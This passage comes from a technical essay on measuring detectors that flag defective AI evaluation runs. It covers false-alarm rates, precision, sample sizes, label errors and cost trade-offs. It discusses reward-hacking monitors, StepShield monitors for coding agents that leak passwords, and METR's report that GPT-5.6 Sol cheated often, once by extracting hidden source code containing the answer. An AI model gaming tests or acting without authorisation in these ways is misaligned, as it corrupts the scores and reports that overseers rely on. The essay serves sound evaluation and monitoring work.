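The monitor with 1 false alarm in 35 caught 9 of 14 exploits, so d is 0.64. At a prevalence of 2%, its precision would be 31% if both measured rates were exact. Precision would be 72% with f at the lower end of its Wilson interval and 8% with f at the upper end. The test results are therefore consistent both with most flags being right and with more than nine in ten being wrong.

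The uncertainty in d affects precision less, even though d was estimated from only 14 exploits. The interval for d runs from 39% to 84%, but with f held at 1/35, precision varies only from 22% to 37% across that range.

The optimistic end of the precision range also depends on which confidence interval is used. Using the Clopper-Pearson lower limit for f would raise it from 72% to 95%, while the pessimistic end would stay at 8%. An evaluator planning a review should rely on the pessimistic end.

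If two detectors have checked the same items, an evaluator can compare them more precisely item by item than by their separate intervals. Given the same prompt and evidence as the stronger monitor, the small 8B monitor caught 4 of the 14 exploits, and its interval of 12% to 55% overlaps the stronger monitor's. But the stronger monitor caught those four exploits and five more, so it was right in all five disagreements. If the two were equally good and the runs independent, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and all five would go the same way 6.3% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, and Arawjo recommends its "mid-p" version, which counts the observed outcome at half weight and gives 3.1% here.

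### Planning the number of examples

If a detector's true false-alarm rate is f, the probability that it flags none of n sound items is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% gives f ≈ 3/n. An evaluator who sees no false alarm in 300 sound items can claim, with 95% confidence, that f is below about 1%. For Benslama's 80 clean controls, the same calculation gives a bound of about 3.7%.

Abbasi and colleagues' text classifier flagged none of 825 sound runs. They report a false-alarm rate of at most 0.4% and a precision of at least 77% at 2% prevalence, although the raw counts would give 0% and 100%.

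The same calculation applies to detection. A detector with a d of 90% would catch 29 out of 29 defects with probability 0.9^29, or about 4.7%. Catching all 29 therefore shows with 95% confidence that d is at least 90%, while catching 28 out of 28 would not be enough. This is why NASA's guidance uses 29 flawed specimens. *Directed Design of Experiments for Validating Probability of Detection Capability* describes 90% detection with 95% confidence as a widely accepted measure of an adequate inspection system, and NASA requires it for fracture-critical metal parts of spacecraft.

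A test can allow for some errors if it is larger. The next table gives the number of items needed for 95% confidence.

| Errors in the test | Defects, to show d ≥ 90% | Sound items, to show f ≤ 5% | Sound items, to show f ≤ 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

These are minimum sizes, and a good detector will often fail a test this small. A detector with a true d of 95% catches all 29 defects only 23% of the time, and one with a true f of 0.5% checks 299 sound items without a false alarm only 22% of the time. Evaluators should therefore plan a larger test and decide beforehand how many errors to allow. If they keep adding items after each error until the detector passes, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

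ASTM's *Data Points* adds that a binomial claim about detection requires the same detection probability on every trial. A set of 29 defects, some blatant and some subtle, therefore supports at most a claim about that mixture.

To estimate a rate rather than just bound it, an evaluator needs about n = 3.84p(1 − p)/h² examples, where p is the expected rate and h is the desired half-width of the 95% interval. Measuring a detection probability d near 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 61 defects, and to within 5 points about 246. Measuring a false-alarm rate f near 5% to within 1 point takes about 1,800 sound items. If only 2% of runs are defective, an evaluator would have to read about 3,000 runs to find 61 natural defects.

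### Several runs of the same task

All of these formulas assume independent items, but runs of the same task are rarely independent. If a task has a loophole, several runs may exploit it in the same way, and a detector that misses one will probably miss the others. Similarly, an unusual but legitimate instruction in a task can cause a false alarm in every run.

Suppose a test set has 100 defective runs, ten from each of ten tasks, and the detector catches 80. Treating the runs as independent gives a Wilson interval of 71% to 87%. If there are m runs per task and the correlation between detection results within a task is ρ, the effective number of runs is

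n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 100 runs carry about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 57–92%. Adding more runs of the same ten tasks would hardly narrow it, because the effective number of independent runs can't exceed 20.

Evaluators can account for this by resampling whole tasks, a method called the cluster bootstrap. From a test set with 50 tasks, they draw 50 tasks at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time they draw a task, they include all of its runs. They calculate d and f for the resulting set, then repeat this several thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each rate are the ends of its 95% interval. To get an interval for precision, they also calculate precision from d and f in each repetition.

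Abbasi and colleagues did this with 117 groups of runs, each from one user task. At a prevalence of 2%, the precision of the monitor built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be 32% on those runs, with an interval from 20% to 59%, so it is unclear from these data whether most of its flags would be right.

With few tasks, the cluster bootstrap is unreliable too. If a detector raised no false alarms in any task, every resampled set also has none, so the interval has zero width. A cautious evaluator can instead apply the 3/n rule, with n as the number of tasks, not runs. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with small sets of clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented differences between clusters gave correct intervals. The textbook formula and its usual adjustment for clusters gave incorrect ones.

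### Defects among the runs that nobody flagged

Reviewing only the flagged runs doesn't show how many problems the detector missed, however many flags there are. Suppose a detector flags 132 of 2,000 runs, and reviewers confirm 34 of those flags. If they review no other runs, the detection probability d appears to be 100%, because the only known problems are the ones the detector flagged.

Suppose they also read a random sample of 200 of the 1,868 unflagged runs and find one defect. Each run in the sample represents 1,868/200 = 9.34 unflagged runs, so the detector missed an estimated 9.3 defects:

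d = 34 / (34 + 9.34) = 0.78

Adding the single miss without this weighting would give 34/35, or 97%.

The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on one defect. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 1 in 200 is 0.013% to 2.75%, or between 0.2 and 51 missed defects among the unflagged runs. That puts d between about 40% and 99%. The upper limit falls to 97% because the reviewers have already found one miss. If they read 1,000 unflagged runs and found five defects, the range would narrow to about 61% to 87%.

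The same review measures f much more precisely. It found 98 false alarms among roughly 1,957 sound runs, so f is about 5.0%. Even 51 missed defects would raise f only to 5.1%.

Reviewers can find more misses for the same effort if they sample suspicious runs more often. The estimate remains valid if they weight each run by the inverse of its chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses this method to estimate how often users see prohibited content. Items with higher risk scores from an existing model are more likely to be sampled, but the scores don't affect how the items are labeled. For three kinds of content, sampling this way raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

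Sampling suspicious items too heavily makes the estimate worse. In a simulation with the number of labels fixed at 10,000, Dobi and colleagues found that sampling in proportion to the risk score made the interval 46% narrower than ignoring the score. Sampling in proportion to the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, even though a fifth of the sampled items were violations. The estimate was then dominated by a few items that had been unlikely to be sampled and so had very large weights. For a transcript monitor, these would be defective runs with very low suspicion scores, which the monitor misses and a sample of borderline runs leaves out.

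### Wrong labels

The calculations so far treat the reviewers' labels as correct. If a set of supposedly sound items contains some unnoticed defects, a good detector will flag many of them, and the evaluator will count those flags as false alarms. Take a detector with d = 0.90 and f = 0.01, and suppose 2% of the items labelled sound are really defective. The measured false-alarm rate is

0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.028

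This is nearly three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the apparent false alarms are correct detections. Mislabelling sound items as defective lowers the measured detection probability. If 10% of the items labelled defective are sound, the same detector appears to have a d of 81%.

Labels from a single reviewer may be too inaccurate to measure a very low false-alarm rate. Dobi and colleagues compared single human reviews with majority votes of three, using experts' labels as the standard. In two policy areas, the majority vote lowered the reviewers' false-alarm rate by 1.9 and 1.3 percentage points and raised recall by about 3 points. A single reviewer who wrongly labels more than 1% of sound items can't establish whether a detector's false-alarm rate is 0.5% or 1%.

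Reviewers often recheck a label when the detector disagrees with it. Rechecking only those labels favours the detector, because it corrects errors that count against the detector and leaves errors that the label and the detector share. Reviewers should also recheck a random sample of the labels the detector agrees with, without seeing its verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its human labels are biased toward the verdict of the language model being checked, because the labelling form showed that verdict.

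Labels from a language model can make two groups appear to differ when they don't. Arawjo simulated experiments that compared groups using such labels and found many false positives even when the model agreed closely with people. For ratings on a scale, the risk was highest at agreement scores of about 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers commonly call "almost perfect". For yes-or-no labels, higher agreement reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. If a language model supplies the labels, a difference in a detector's false-alarm rate between two models might therefore reflect only the labelling model's bias toward one of them.

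### Estimating prevalence from the flags

Evaluators often want to know how common a defect is, not just which runs to review. The share of runs that a detector flags, q, is a biased estimate of prevalence because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. It equals the denominator of the precision formula:

q = πd + (1 − π)f = f + π(d − f)

Solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (d − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to accuracy scores from language-model graders.

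For rare defects, the result depends mostly on f. The table shows the estimated prevalence when a detector flags 6.64% of runs.

| Assumed d | Assumed f | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 4% | 3.2% |
| 0.87 | 5% | 2.0% |
| 0.87 | 6% | 0.8% |
| 0.80 | 5% | 2.2% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 1.8% |

Changing the false-alarm rate f by one percentage point changes the estimated prevalence by more than half, while changing the detection probability d by 15 points hardly affects it. If f were 7%, the estimate would be negative.

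Dobi and colleagues give the variance of the estimate when separate samples supply q, d and f:

Var(π) ≈ (Var(q) + π²Var(d) + (1 − π)²Var(f)) / (d − f)²

At a prevalence of 2%, the formula multiplies the variance of d by 0.0004 and the variance of f by 0.96. Suppose the evaluator measures q on 2,000 runs, d on 100 defects and f on 500 sound items. The estimate is then 2.0% plus or minus 2.6 percentage points, an interval that includes zero. Doubling the number of defects would make almost no difference, but using 5,000 sound items would narrow the interval to between 0.5% and 3.5%. Dobi and colleagues therefore size their validation samples by the number of items without a violation.

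The number of labels can matter far more than the number of items scored. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs from different peer reviewers, which a classifier had marked as similar or not. In the labelled set, the classifier recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly marked 3 of the 94 dissimilar ones (3.2%). The Wilson interval for that false-alarm rate runs from 1% to 9%. To include this uncertainty, each of the analysis's 10,000 repetitions resampled whole papers and drew new values of d and f from binomial distributions. The analysis set the corrected estimate to zero when the share of marked pairs fell below 3.2%.

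With even fewer labels, the correction can produce impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated the false-alarm rate for one film catalogue from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected percentages were negative.

The formula also fails when a detector flags nothing. In one batch of conversations with transaction agents described in *Catching One in Five* (2026), the automated check raised no flags, so the corrected prevalence was zero or less, although human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects. For other batches, the available d referred to patterns of failure, while q counted single conversation turns. The formula requires all three rates to use the same unit, so the paper treats the corrected figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

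*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when d − f is small. If d is 0.30 and f is 0.20, an error of one percentage point in q changes the estimated prevalence by ten points. The paper also notes that reusing d and f for another model requires the detector to behave the same way on both models, which it may not do if one model fails more often than the other.

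An alternative called prediction-powered inference avoids this assumption by using a random sample of labelled runs from the same evaluation. It starts with the share of those runs that have defects. If the detector flags a larger share of the full set than of the sample, the sample probably contained too few defects, so the method raises the estimate by a fraction of the difference, set to minimise the estimate's variance.

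How much this helps depends on the correlation between flags and true labels. Arawjo suggests that a detector is worth using only if the squared correlation is at least 0.4, and that a detector below 0.2 is too poor. With d = 0.87, f = 0.05 and a prevalence of 2%, the squared correlation is only about 0.21. Adding the flags would then improve the estimate by at most as much as adding about 27% more human labels. A detector that is useful for finding defects may therefore add little to a random sample when the aim is to count them.

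### What to report

Published results often lack the numbers needed for these calculations. *Detector Quality Metrics* describes what garak, a tool that tests language models for failures such as jailbreaks, publishes about its detectors. The results file includes precision, recall, the evaluation date and often the number of samples. It gives intervals only for F1, which combines precision and recall and therefore changes with the prevalence in the test set. A reader can calculate the false-alarm rate f as one minus the "pass recall", but not its interval. In the documentation's example, recall is 0.90, pass recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.85, which garak classes as "excellent". At a prevalence of 2%, that detector would have a precision of 7%.

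A report should also state how the evaluator chose the threshold. Choosing the threshold that works best on the test data makes the measured rates too favourable, and a threshold chosen on other data may not work as well on the test data. Abbasi and colleagues set their thresholds to catch 80% of attacks in the training data, but one of their detectors caught only 68% in the test data. Another detector had a false-alarm rate of 12% to 32%, depending on the kind of work, but the rate rose to between 50% and 72% when they tested it on a kind of work absent from its training data. Confidence intervals cover only chance variation in sampling, so the original intervals would not have accounted for these changes.

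The detector's version matters because a new model or prompt can change both rates. The same version may also give different answers when a call is repeated. When Abbasi and colleagues repeated about 500 calls to each of two monitors, the verdict matched the original 97% of the time. The 3% of verdicts that changed is large compared with an f of 1%.

The table below is an example report with invented numbers. Each run comes from a different task, so the Wilson intervals in brackets need no adjustment for clustering. Both columns have the same false-alarm rates because the detector gives one suspicion score for all kinds of defect.

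| Entry | Grader tampering | Hardcoded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Raises the run's score by 0.5 or more | Raises the run's score by less than 0.5 |
| Defective runs | 60 | 40 |
| Sound runs | 300 honest successes, 200 honest failures | The same 500 runs |
| Detection probability d | 57 of 60, 95% (86–98%) | 28 of 40, 70% (55–82%) |
| False-alarm rate f, honest successes | 3 of 300, 1.0% (0.3–2.9%) | 3 of 300, 1.0% (0.3–2.9%) |
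| False-alarm rate f, honest failures | 12 of 200, 6.0% (3.5–10.2%) | 12 of 200, 6.0% (3.5–10.2%) |
| Threshold | Score of 7 out of 10 | Score of 7 out of 10 |
| How the threshold was fixed | On 400 other runs, before this test | On 400 other runs, before this test |
| Source of labels | Planted defects, confirmed by replaying the run | Majority of three reviewers who had not seen the score |
| Source of the sound runs | Random sample, read by three reviewers | Random sample, read by three reviewers |
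| Detector version | Model release of 1 September 2026, prompt 4 | Model release of 1 September 2026, prompt 4 |

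## When is a detector worse than none, even if every flag is handled with care?

A detector with well-measured error rates can still leave an evaluator worse off than having no detector. A false alarm may cause a sound run to be recorded as a failure or take an hour of a reviewer's time. When defects are rare, false alarms can do more harm than the detector prevents, even if people handle every flag correctly.

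### Acting on every flag

Let M be the loss from a missed defect and F the loss from a false alarm, in the same unit. Without a detector, every defect is missed, so the expected loss per item is πM, where π is the prevalence of defects.

Now suppose the evaluator acts on every flag automatically, for example by counting each flagged run as a failure. The defects that the detector misses still cost M each, and each sound item that it flags costs F. The expected cost per item is

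π(1 − d)M + (1 − π)fF

The detector helps if this is less than πM, which happens when

d / f > ((1 − π) / π) × (F / M)

The left side is how many times more likely the detector is to flag a defective item than a sound one. The right side is the number of sound items per defective one, multiplied by the relative harm of a false alarm.

METR's best monitor for reward hacking had d = 0.87 and f = 0.05, a ratio of 17.4. At a prevalence of 2% there are 49 sound runs for each defective one, so the monitor helps only if F is below 17.4/49 of M, or about 0.36M. In the earlier batch of 2,000 runs, it would miss about 5 of the 40 defects and raise 98 false alarms. If a false alarm does a tenth as much harm as a missed defect, the monitor lowers the total harm from 40M to about 15M. If the two errors do equal harm, it raises the total to about 103M.

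Equivalently, precision must exceed F/(F + M). If both errors are equally harmful, more than half of the flags must be right, which for this monitor requires a prevalence above 5.4%.

M is an average over all defects, but a detector may catch the minor ones and miss the severe ones. In the earlier example with eight minor defects and two severe ones, the detector found 84% of the defects but removed only 56% of the score inflation. If the harm from a defect is proportional to the inflation it causes, the calculation should use 0.56 in place of d. With f = 0.05 and a prevalence of 2%, the highest tolerable F then falls from 0.34M to 0.23M.

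The break-even point is also as uncertain as the false-alarm rate f. Kezendirane's stronger monitor caught 9 of 14 exploits and flagged 1 of 35 honest failures. If those rates were exact, it would break even at F = 0.46M for a prevalence of 2%. But the break-even is 2.6M at the low end of the confidence interval for f and 0.09M at the high end, so we can't tell from this test whether automatic action would help or do harm.

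A defect may still cause some loss when the detector catches it, for instance because the evaluator has to repeat the run. Ulvila and Gaffney allow for this in their analysis of intrusion detectors by subtracting the cost of responding to a real intrusion from the cost of missing it. M is then the loss avoided by catching a defect, which may be much smaller than the loss from missing it.

### Checking each flag first

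Instead of acting on flags automatically, the evaluator can have a person check each one, at a cost of r per flag. If the reviewer always reaches the right verdict, a false alarm costs only r, and the expected cost per item is

π(1 − d)M + (πd + (1 − π)f)r

This is less than πM if precision is greater than r/M. On the 2,000 runs precision is 26%, so checking flags is better than having no detector if the loss from a review (r) is less than about a quarter of the loss from a missed defect (M).

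Reviewing a flagged run costs less than acting on it automatically if r is below (1 − precision)F, which is 0.74F here. About 0.28% of the unflagged runs are defective, so if a review costs less than 0.0028M, the evaluator should read all 2,000 runs and doesn't need the detector. The detector is worth using as a filter only if a review costs between 0.0028M and 0.26M.

Both ends of that range are higher for faulty tasks, because such tasks are common. The illustrative task auditor from the earlier discussion of SWE-Bench Pro had a precision of 74%, and 14% of the tasks it didn't flag were faulty. It is a useful filter if the cost of checking a task is between 14% and 74% of the damage from leaving a faulty one in place. A faulty task can distort the score of every model run on the benchmark, so an expert check will often cost less than 14% of that damage. In that case the maintainers should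 check every task, and can use the auditor's findings only to decide which tasks to check first.

Reviewers make mistakes. Suppose they confirm 90% of the real defects among the flags and uphold 10% of the false alarms. On the 2,000 runs, they then catch about 31 defects and penalise about 10 sound runs. If F equals M, the detector helps only if r is below about 0.16M. Even this threshold assumes that reviewers examine every flag with equal care, which they may stop doing after many false alarms.

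### Accepting or rejecting everything

So far the alternative to a detector has been to accept every item. An evaluator could also reject every item, for example by declining to report any score from a suspect test. That costs nothing for defective items and F for each sound one, or (1 − π)F per item. Ulvila and Gaffney require a detector to beat both defaults. In the notation used here, it does so when

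((1 − π) / π) × f / d < M / F < ((1 − π) / π) × (1 − f) / (1 − d)

For METR's monitor at a prevalence of 2%, a missed defect has to cost between 2.8 and 358 times as much as a false alarm. Below that range the evaluator does better to accept every run, and above it to reject every run. The same inequality gives a range of prevalence for each cost ratio:

| Cost of a missed defect | Accept everything if prevalence is below | Reject everything if prevalence is above |
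|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 5.4% | 88% |
| 10 false alarms | 0.57% | 42% |
| 100 false alarms | 0.06% | 6.8% |

When missed defects do more harm, the detector becomes useful at a lower prevalence, but rejecting everything also becomes the better choice at a lower prevalence. The task auditor, with d = 0.67 and f = 0.10, beats both keeping every task and dropping every task on a benchmark with 30% faulty tasks only if keeping a faulty task does between 0.35 and 6.4 times as much harm as dropping a sound one. If it does more than 6.4 times as much, the evaluator shouldn't use the benchmark until someone has checked all of it.

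These comparisons hold the threshold fixed, and an evaluator who can move it has more options. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes another kind of response, waiting-time policies, as a middle course between acting on every signal, which is expensive when intruders are rare, and ignoring them all.

### The base-rate argument in intrusion detection

Computer security researchers worked through this problem more than 25 years ago. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson imagined a site with a few tens of workstations that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy alone and forgetting how rare the event is.

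With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the site has about one false alarm a day. Precision is 66% if the detector catches every intrusion and 58% if it catches 70% of them. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, the site has about 100 false alarms a day, and precision is about 2% at best. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance, because a large difference in detection probability has little effect on precision.

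Low precision doesn't by itself make a detector worse than none. At Axelsson's rate of 1 in 1,000, staff would investigate 102 alarms to stop two intrusions, which is worthwhile if an intrusion costs more than 51 investigations. Axelsson's pessimism comes partly from assuming that staff would learn to ignore the alarms even when they had time to investigate them all.

Ulvila and Gaffney's analysis of the 1998 DARPA test shows how a detector can be valuable when most of its alarms are false. They assumed that missing an intrusion is 500 times as bad as responding to a false alarm. Ignoring all 43 intrusions in the day's traffic would then be as bad as 21,500 false alarms, and treating all 660,000 sessions as intrusions would be as bad as about 660,000. At its best setting, the detector misses 12 intrusions and raises 99 false alarms, which is equivalent to about 6,100 false alarms. That is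 less than a third of the total from ignoring every intrusion, even though only 24% of the detector's alarms are correct.

That result depends heavily on the cost ratio. If a missed intrusion cost only three times as much as a false alarm, the 31 detected intrusions would save 93 units and the 99 false alarms would cost 99, so the detector at this setting would be slightly worse than none. Ulvila and Gaffney therefore argue against ranking detectors by false-alarm rate or AUROC alone, since neither includes prevalence or costs.

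Maximising precision isn't a sound goal either. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon point out in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* that precision reaches its maximum as the false-alarm rate goes to zero, even if the detection probability goes to zero too. A detector that flags only one blatant case of cheating has perfect precision but prevents almost none of the damage.

Cárdenas and colleagues also warn that operators may not know the prevalence or the costs in advance, and that both can change during use. An evaluator who doesn't know the exact values can calculate the range in which the detector helps and check whether all plausible values fall inside it. If M/F is probably between 10 and 100, METR's monitor is worth using at a prevalence of 2%. If M/F could be anywhere from 1 to 10, it is unclear whether the monitor is worth using.

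### A detector that carries almost no information

A detector that flags defective and sound items at the same rate (d = f) is worthless at any prevalence, because a flag doesn't change the probability that an item is defective. Ulvila and Gaffney note that if d is lower than f, an operator can gain by doing the opposite of what the detector indicates.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested several monitors that come close to this. Its benchmark concerns coding agents that do something unauthorised, such as leaking passwords, so it measures safety monitors rather than checks of evaluations. One monitor, StaticGuard, searches each step of a run for 847 text patterns taken from security rule sets. It flagged 93 of 108 rogue runs (86%) and 84 of 108 clean runs (78%).

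At the benchmark's rogue rate of 8.1%, a flag from StaticGuard raises the probability that a run is rogue only to 8.9%. If the runs are independent, the difference between its detection and false-alarm rates has a 95% interval of about −2 to 19 percentage points, so the true difference could be zero. Its correct flags came on average five steps before the agent did anything wrong, because most of them were triggered by ordinary code that matched its patterns.

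The next table evaluates the inequality for both defaults, using the published rates and a prevalence of 8.1%. ConstraintGuard enforces 23 categories of behavioural rules, LLMJudge is a language model (GPT-4.1-mini), and HybridGuard combines LLMJudge with StaticGuard.

| Monitor | d | f | M/F at which it beats both defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| StaticGuard | 86% | 78% | 10 to 18 |
| ConstraintGuard | 24% | 25% | None |
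| HybridGuard | 76% | 44% | 7 to 26 |
| LLMJudge | 95% | 6% | 0.7 to 230 |

StaticGuard is useful only if a missed rogue run is between 10 and 18 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who can't estimate this ratio that precisely might as well choose one of the defaults. LLMJudge is useful over almost the whole plausible range of ratios.

HybridGuard did much worse than LLMJudge alone. It uses StaticGuard's pattern-based verdict on every step where that verdict is confident, and sends only the uncertain steps to the language model. This avoids about three quarters of the model calls, but StaticGuard's confident mistakes never reach the language model, which might have corrected them.

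Adding a weak detector to a strong one can help. Ulvila and Gaffney added a second intrusion detector that was worse than the first at every setting, and the expected loss per session fell from the equivalent of about 0.009 false alarms to 0.005. Their calculation assumes that the administrator sees both reports before deciding and that the two detectors make independent errors. Neither assumption holds for HybridGuard, where the patterns often determine the result before the language model has checked the step.

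The ranking of the monitors also depends on which clean runs are used. In a larger set, whose clean runs came from templates the developers had used to write the patterns, StaticGuard flagged 18.6% of clean runs and LLMJudge flagged 36.4%. Someone who tested only on this set could have concluded that LLMJudge, not StaticGuard, had too many false alarms. Felicia and colleagues consider the smaller set more reliable because its templates were new to both monitors.

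### How false alarms change a benchmark score

For a benchmark, the damage from each kind of error can be measured directly in percentage points. Let s be the share of all runs that are honest passes and h the share that passed by reward hacking. The correct score is s, and without a detector the evaluator reports s + h. If the evaluator counts every flagged run as a failure, the expected score is

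s(1 − f) + h(1 − d)

Suppose s = 0.60 and h = 0.01. With d = 0.87 and f = 0.05, the score is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.13 = 57.1%, which is 2.9 points too low. Without a detector, the score would be 61%, which is 1 point too high. The detector removes 0.87 points of false credit but also 3 points of real credit.

The score's error is equally large with and without the detector when f = h(2 − d)/s, about 1.9% here. A detector with a higher false-alarm rate makes the score less accurate than having no detector. At f = 0.22%, the remaining misses and the false alarms cancel, so the score is right on average, although some individual runs still have the wrong mark.

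The break-even rate depends on how common hacked passes are compared with honest ones. The table uses the same detector on four imaginary tests.

| Honest passes | Hacked passes | Error without detector | Error if flagged runs fail | Break-even f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | +1.0 points | −0.4 points | 11.3% |
| 60% | 1% | +1.0 points | −2.9 points | 1.9% |
| 60% | 4% | +4.0 points | −2.5 points | 7.5% |
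| 90% | 1% | +1.0 points | −4.4 points | 1.3% |

The detector improves the score on a hard test and worsens it on an easy one, because an easy test has more honest passes that can be wrongly flagged. Only the false-alarm rate among honest passes matters, since flagging a run that has already failed doesn't change its mark. An average rate that includes honest failures may therefore be too high or too low.

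Adding runs doesn't reduce the error from false alarms. Chance variation in a score of 60% is about ±2.1 points with 2,000 independent runs and about ±0.7 points with 20,000, but the false-alarm error is 2.9 points in both cases. The larger test would therefore produce a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value.

A score that is too low can be dangerous. In the earlier example, a developer adds safeguards to any model that scores above 20%. Suppose a model honestly solves 20.5% of the tasks and hacks another 1%. Failing every flagged run lowers its score to 19.6%, so the developer doesn't add the safeguards. Without the detector, its score would have been 21.5%, which is slightly less accurate but leads to the right decision.

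If reviewers check the flags and reliably clear the honest runs, the expected score in the main example is 60.1%. They need to read only the flagged passes, because clearing a failed run doesn't change the score. In 1,000 runs, they would read about 39 of the 58 flags.

### Discarding flagged runs

The evaluator can also leave flagged runs out of the calculation. If the detector flags honest passes and honest failures at the same rate, the false alarms remove equal proportions of both, and the score becomes

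(s(1 − f) + h(1 − d)) / ((1 − h)(1 − f) + h(1 − d))

In the main example this is 0.5713/0.9418, or 60.7%. The pass rate among runs without hacking is 0.60/0.99, or 60.6%, so the false alarms have almost no effect. The result is still 0.7 points above the 60% pass rate when hacked runs count as failures, because most of those runs are excluded from the total.

The remedy fails if the two false-alarm rates differ. Suppose the detector flags 2% of honest passes and 10% of honest failures, the same invented rates used earlier for an easy and a hard test. Discarding flagged runs then removes far more failures than passes and raises the score to 62.7%, which is 2.7 points too high. Without a detector, the error is 1 point. Counting flagged runs as failures would give 58.9%, or 1.1 points too low.

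A detector can reverse a ranking if its false-alarm rate differs between models. Suppose model A passes 60% of its runs and model B passes 58%, and neither ever hacks. If the detector flags 5% of A's runs and 1% of B's, counting flagged runs as failures lowers A's score to 57.0% and B's to 57.4%. Discarding the flagged runs restores the correct order, as long as the detector flags each model's passes and failures at the same rate. But if it flagged 10% of B's failures and none of its passes, discarding would raise B's score to 60.5%, above A's 60%.

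Such differences are plausible because a detector may flag one model's style of work more often than another's. Almost all the false alarms behind METR's 5% rate, for instance, came from two Claude models. An evaluator comparing two models should measure f separately for each, on passes and failures.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, the treatment of flagged runs made a very large difference to a published result. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

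| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

How cheating is scored also affects how the model compares with others. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the standard method puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, but counting the cheating as success makes Sol's estimate more than ten times higher.

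The spread among the three estimates shows how much can depend on a limited number of flagged runs, and wrongly flagging honest successes on the longest tasks would lower the standard estimate too. The spread isn't evidence of false alarms, because all three estimates start from the same set of runs that METR identified as cheating and would differ just as much if every one of those runs really involved cheating. METR doesn't give a false-alarm rate for that identification.

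Discarding the cheating runs didn't solve the problem here because they weren't spread evenly over the tasks. Removing them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours. Counting them as failures keeps those tasks in the calculation, but a run with cheating doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly.

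METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement, and considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons as long as 270 hours. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

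## What do frequent false alarms do to the people who review them?

People who work with alarms often respond less after many have proved false or needed no action. This decline is called alarm fatigue, and it is a common complaint in hospital wards and in security operations centres, where analysts watch a company's network. The calculations so far leave it out, because they assume that a reviewer opens every flag and reads each one with equal care. If evaluation reviewers also develop alarm fatigue, the detection probability d overstates the share of defects that anyone acts on.

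### Compliance and reliance

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, distinguish two responses to an alarm system, compliance and reliance. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler describe compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. A reviewer complies with a detector by opening a transcript it flagged and relies on it by skipping the unflagged ones.

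In principle, compliance should depend on the precision of the flags, and reliance on the share of unflagged items that are sound. For METR's monitor and the 2,000 runs with 2% defective, 26% of flagged runs are defective and 99.7% of unflagged runs are sound. A sensible reviewer would therefore trust unflagged runs almost completely and doubt the flags. An evaluator that takes this too far catches fewer defects than it did without the detector.

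Suppose a team used to read 600 of the 2,000 runs, chosen at random, and recognised every defect it saw. It caught 30% of the defects, or 12 of 40. The team then adopts the monitor, stops the spot checks and opens only a quarter of the flags. If the opened flags are typical of the rest, it catches

0.87 × 0.25 = 0.22

or about 9 of the 40. To match the old result, it would have to open 0.30/0.87, or 34%, of the flags. Keeping a third of the spot checks, enough to catch 10% of defects, doesn't quite close the gap either. The team would catch 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.10, or just under 30%.

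The loss in this example comes from the combination of low compliance and high reliance, not from the detector. The team now reads about 33 transcripts instead of 600 and finds far more defects per transcript than before. If it opened all 133 flags, it would catch about 35 defects and still spend less than a quarter of the old reading time. An evaluator who wants to know whether a detector helps therefore has to measure what the reviewers do as well as what the detector flags.

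### False alarms in a flight simulator

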